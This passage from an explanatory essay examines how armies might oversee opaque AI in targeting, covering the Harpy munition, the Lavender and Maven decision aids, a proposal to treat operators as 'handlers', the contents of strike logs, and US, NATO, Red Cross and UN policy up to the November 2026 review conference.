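iPRAW, the international panel on autonomous weapons, raises a more general objection. Staff may draw a sensible boundary around an area, but conditions inside it can change after launch, and the system would have to notice the change. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians move close to one of the possible targets. Over a one-hour patrol the risk is 2 per cent, but over nine hours it is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent.

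Shorter missions reduce this risk without additional sensing, but they also remove much of the Harpy's military value. Better sensors are a less certain remedy. If an image model has to detect that a school bus has arrived, the safeguard is as opaque as the weapon it protects against. A person watching through a camera could recognise the bus, but only while the radio link works.

The 2023 US directive addresses part of iPRAW's objection by requiring a weapon to stop or obtain further input from its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. A clock and a satellite navigation receiver can enforce the time and area constraints very reliably, but they cannot detect whether a bus is in the area.

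Limits are harder to enforce on decision aids, because a ranking program isn't constrained by fuel or a perimeter. An army can forbid its staff to use the program on people, or cap the number of nominations each reviewer receives per hour. But superiors can drop such rules when they choose, as the reported changes to Lavender's threshold suggest.

### Operators as handlers

In July 2026, Wood extended his comparison with animals, proposing that armies treat the operators of opaque systems as "handlers" of particular systems, like military dog handlers, rather than as users of a product. He describes how operators might gain the familiarity with their systems that he values more than explanations.

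Handlers would start work before the system was finished. They would learn what data the engineers trained it on, watch it make mistakes, see how the engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to halt the strike if it was too dangerous for civilians. After the mission, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say in any retraining.

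Wood expects this experience to give handlers reliable "gut feelings" for when they have no time to check data or read an explanation. He also thinks it would settle who is responsible, since a dog's handler answers for the dog's mistakes.

Wood admits that the comparison with dogs has limits. A fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, while one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Dogs misbehave out of fear or frenzy, whereas software fails because of programming errors, jamming, or poor or poisoned training data, so a handler has to watch for different signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program and installing it in a vehicle only before deployment, so that the handlers can accept losing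 the vehicle.

The proposal is attractive for a small unit that operates one kind of drone. It gives operators knowledge that no manual contains, and deliberate attempts to break a system will probably reveal more than routine practice. But a handler's familiarity with a system, like a test record, is based on a sample of cases. A handler who watches 300 ordinary runs has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Wood agrees that even a handler who knows a system well can't be sure how it will behave in a new environment.

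Familiarity can also go out of date. Unlike a dog, a model may change overnight with an update, and a handler whose instincts come from the old version could then be worse off than a newcomer who doesn't trust the model at all.

Good instincts also require feedback. A dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has obeyed, but an analyst who uses a program that scores people may never learn whether the man it selected was a militant. Years of practice might make her more confident without making her more accurate. Wood's approach therefore suits weapons with visible results much better than it suits programs like Lavender. It is also hard to apply to Maven, which has more than 100,000 users, or to language models that a company trained before the army bought them.

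Making the handler responsible is fair only if the army gives her what is promised in the proposal. If she joined after training, or if her superiors punish her for refusing to launch, she would take the blame for flaws she had no chance to discover.

### Practical judgment

Wood and Rebera rely on the operator's character as well as her familiarity with the system. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the army may lawfully attack, but fail to detect a moral reason to spare him. An operator with good judgment, well-trained intuitions and a minimum of knowledge about the system may notice that reason.

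They argue that nobody can reduce this ability to rules, because if anyone could, engineers would probably have programmed it already. That inference is hasty, because programmers could presumably have written Maven's new check for outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, but nobody had. People may now be leaving some checks to human judgment only because nobody has automated them yet.

Judgment also depends on facts. A virtuous reviewer who saw only the old database entry for Minab would have had no more reason to doubt it than a careless one. Her virtue would have helped if it had led her to look for a recent photograph, which would have taken time. Wood and Rebera recognise that judgment takes time when they describe it as a finite resource. An army that accepted this would send each reviewer far fewer than the 50 recommendations an hour that each member of a staff of 20 would receive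 at Maven's reported speed.

Many of the relevant traits are regarded as impossible to quantify, so it's hard to know whether training has produced them, but armies can measure the results. If trainees reject more of a system's wrong outputs after a course without rejecting more of its right ones, their judgment of that system has improved, whatever the reason.

### What a log must contain

A log of an AI-assisted strike has to hold more than the *Vincennes* recordings did, partly because engineers may have replaced the software by the time investigators arrive. To reconstruct a decision, investigators would need:

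- the input data, with the source and date of each item;
- the exact version of the model, and its settings, such as thresholds, target lists and search areas;
- the full output, including scores and the alternatives that the software ranked lower or discarded;
- what appeared on the operator's screen, and which underlying records she opened;
- each human decision, with the person's name, the time and the reason she gave;
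- the result of the strike, and any later correction to the data.

The clocks used to timestamp all these records must agree. If two differ by 30 seconds, investigators may not be able to tell whether a warning came before or after an officer gave her approval.

A log that preserves the original image and identifies the model version can partly make up for opacity after the event, because investigators can rerun that version on the image and change one thing at a time. If they remove a shadow and the label changes from "tank" to "tractor", they have found something that influenced the result, even though they still can't read the weights. This is harder with language models, which often choose words partly at random. A second run may produce a different answer, so the log has to preserve the text of the original one.

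A log can only include what reached the system. A perfect record of Maven's part in the Minab strike would show the outdated classification and who approved the target, but not the analyst's 2019 note, which was in another system. Written reasons may also be of little use if an officer enters "reviewed and approved" 900 times. Timestamps would be more informative, because they would show whether she spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each target.

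A ground station can keep the Harpy's mission plan and target list, but the measurements from the munition's last seconds would be lost unless it transmitted them, which could reveal its position to the enemy.

Even complete records may not lead to public accountability, because publication depends on the institution under investigation or on a legislature strong enough to compel it. The delayed Minab report is an example.

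### What official policies require

The International Committee of the Red Cross set out the strictest standard in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, area, duration and scale.

This standard concerns a weapon's effects, so a Harpy could meet it over an empty desert and fail it over a city. A well-tested opaque weapon might have very predictable effects, but its supporters would have to argue that an account of its test results counts as an explanation.

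US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It repeats the Pentagon's general principles for AI, under which relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. As Wood notes, the directive does not explain how they should gain this understanding. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment and understanding is enough.

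The directive applies only to weapon systems, but the AI principles apply to the Pentagon's AI in general, including Maven. In June 2026 the president ordered a policy update, due by about early September, that may replace the 2023 wording.

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. They apply to the alliance's version of Maven as well as to weapons. The principle of "explainability and traceability" requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the principle of reliability requires testing within well-defined uses. The principles don't specify an acceptable error rate or a penalty for breaking them.

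### The UN talks

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument.

The group's draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a human sets its target parameters, so the description fits the Harpy. The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

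A later draft, from July 2026, dealt with opacity more directly. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits all four requirements, as well as earlier references to design, development and ethics. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text.

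Something similar to the lost paragraph may have survived. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the group's chair describing a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. If both accounts are right, states dropped the demand that the machine be explainable but still require its users to know what it will do. That is close to Wood's position, and a well-tested opaque weapon could meet this requirement.

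The September 2026 report is the latest text the group has agreed. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes it as non-binding, and governments already interpret it differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

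The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

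The conference agreed on a compromise under which an expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. In October, 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee. Some observers want a process outside the convention, where no single state could veto the result. States banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997, but several of the largest military powers never joined the treaty.

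| Text | Legal force | What it requires | Does it cover decision aids? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on the treaty's parties | A decision on whether a new weapon's use would be illegal | Disputed |
| Red Cross position, 2021 | A recommendation | A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding within the Pentagon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No, but the Pentagon's AI principles do |
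| NATO principles, 2021 | A political commitment | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Yes |
| UN expert group's report, September 2026 | Non-binding | Control and human judgment, and an understanding of likely effects | No |

The most detailed rules thus apply to weapons like the Harpy, while programs that advise people on targets fall under broad principles. The UN draft of December 2025 would have states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. This division is odd, because automation bias is at least as serious a problem for an officer who approves or rejects a program's recommendations all day, and the draft would not have applied to that program.
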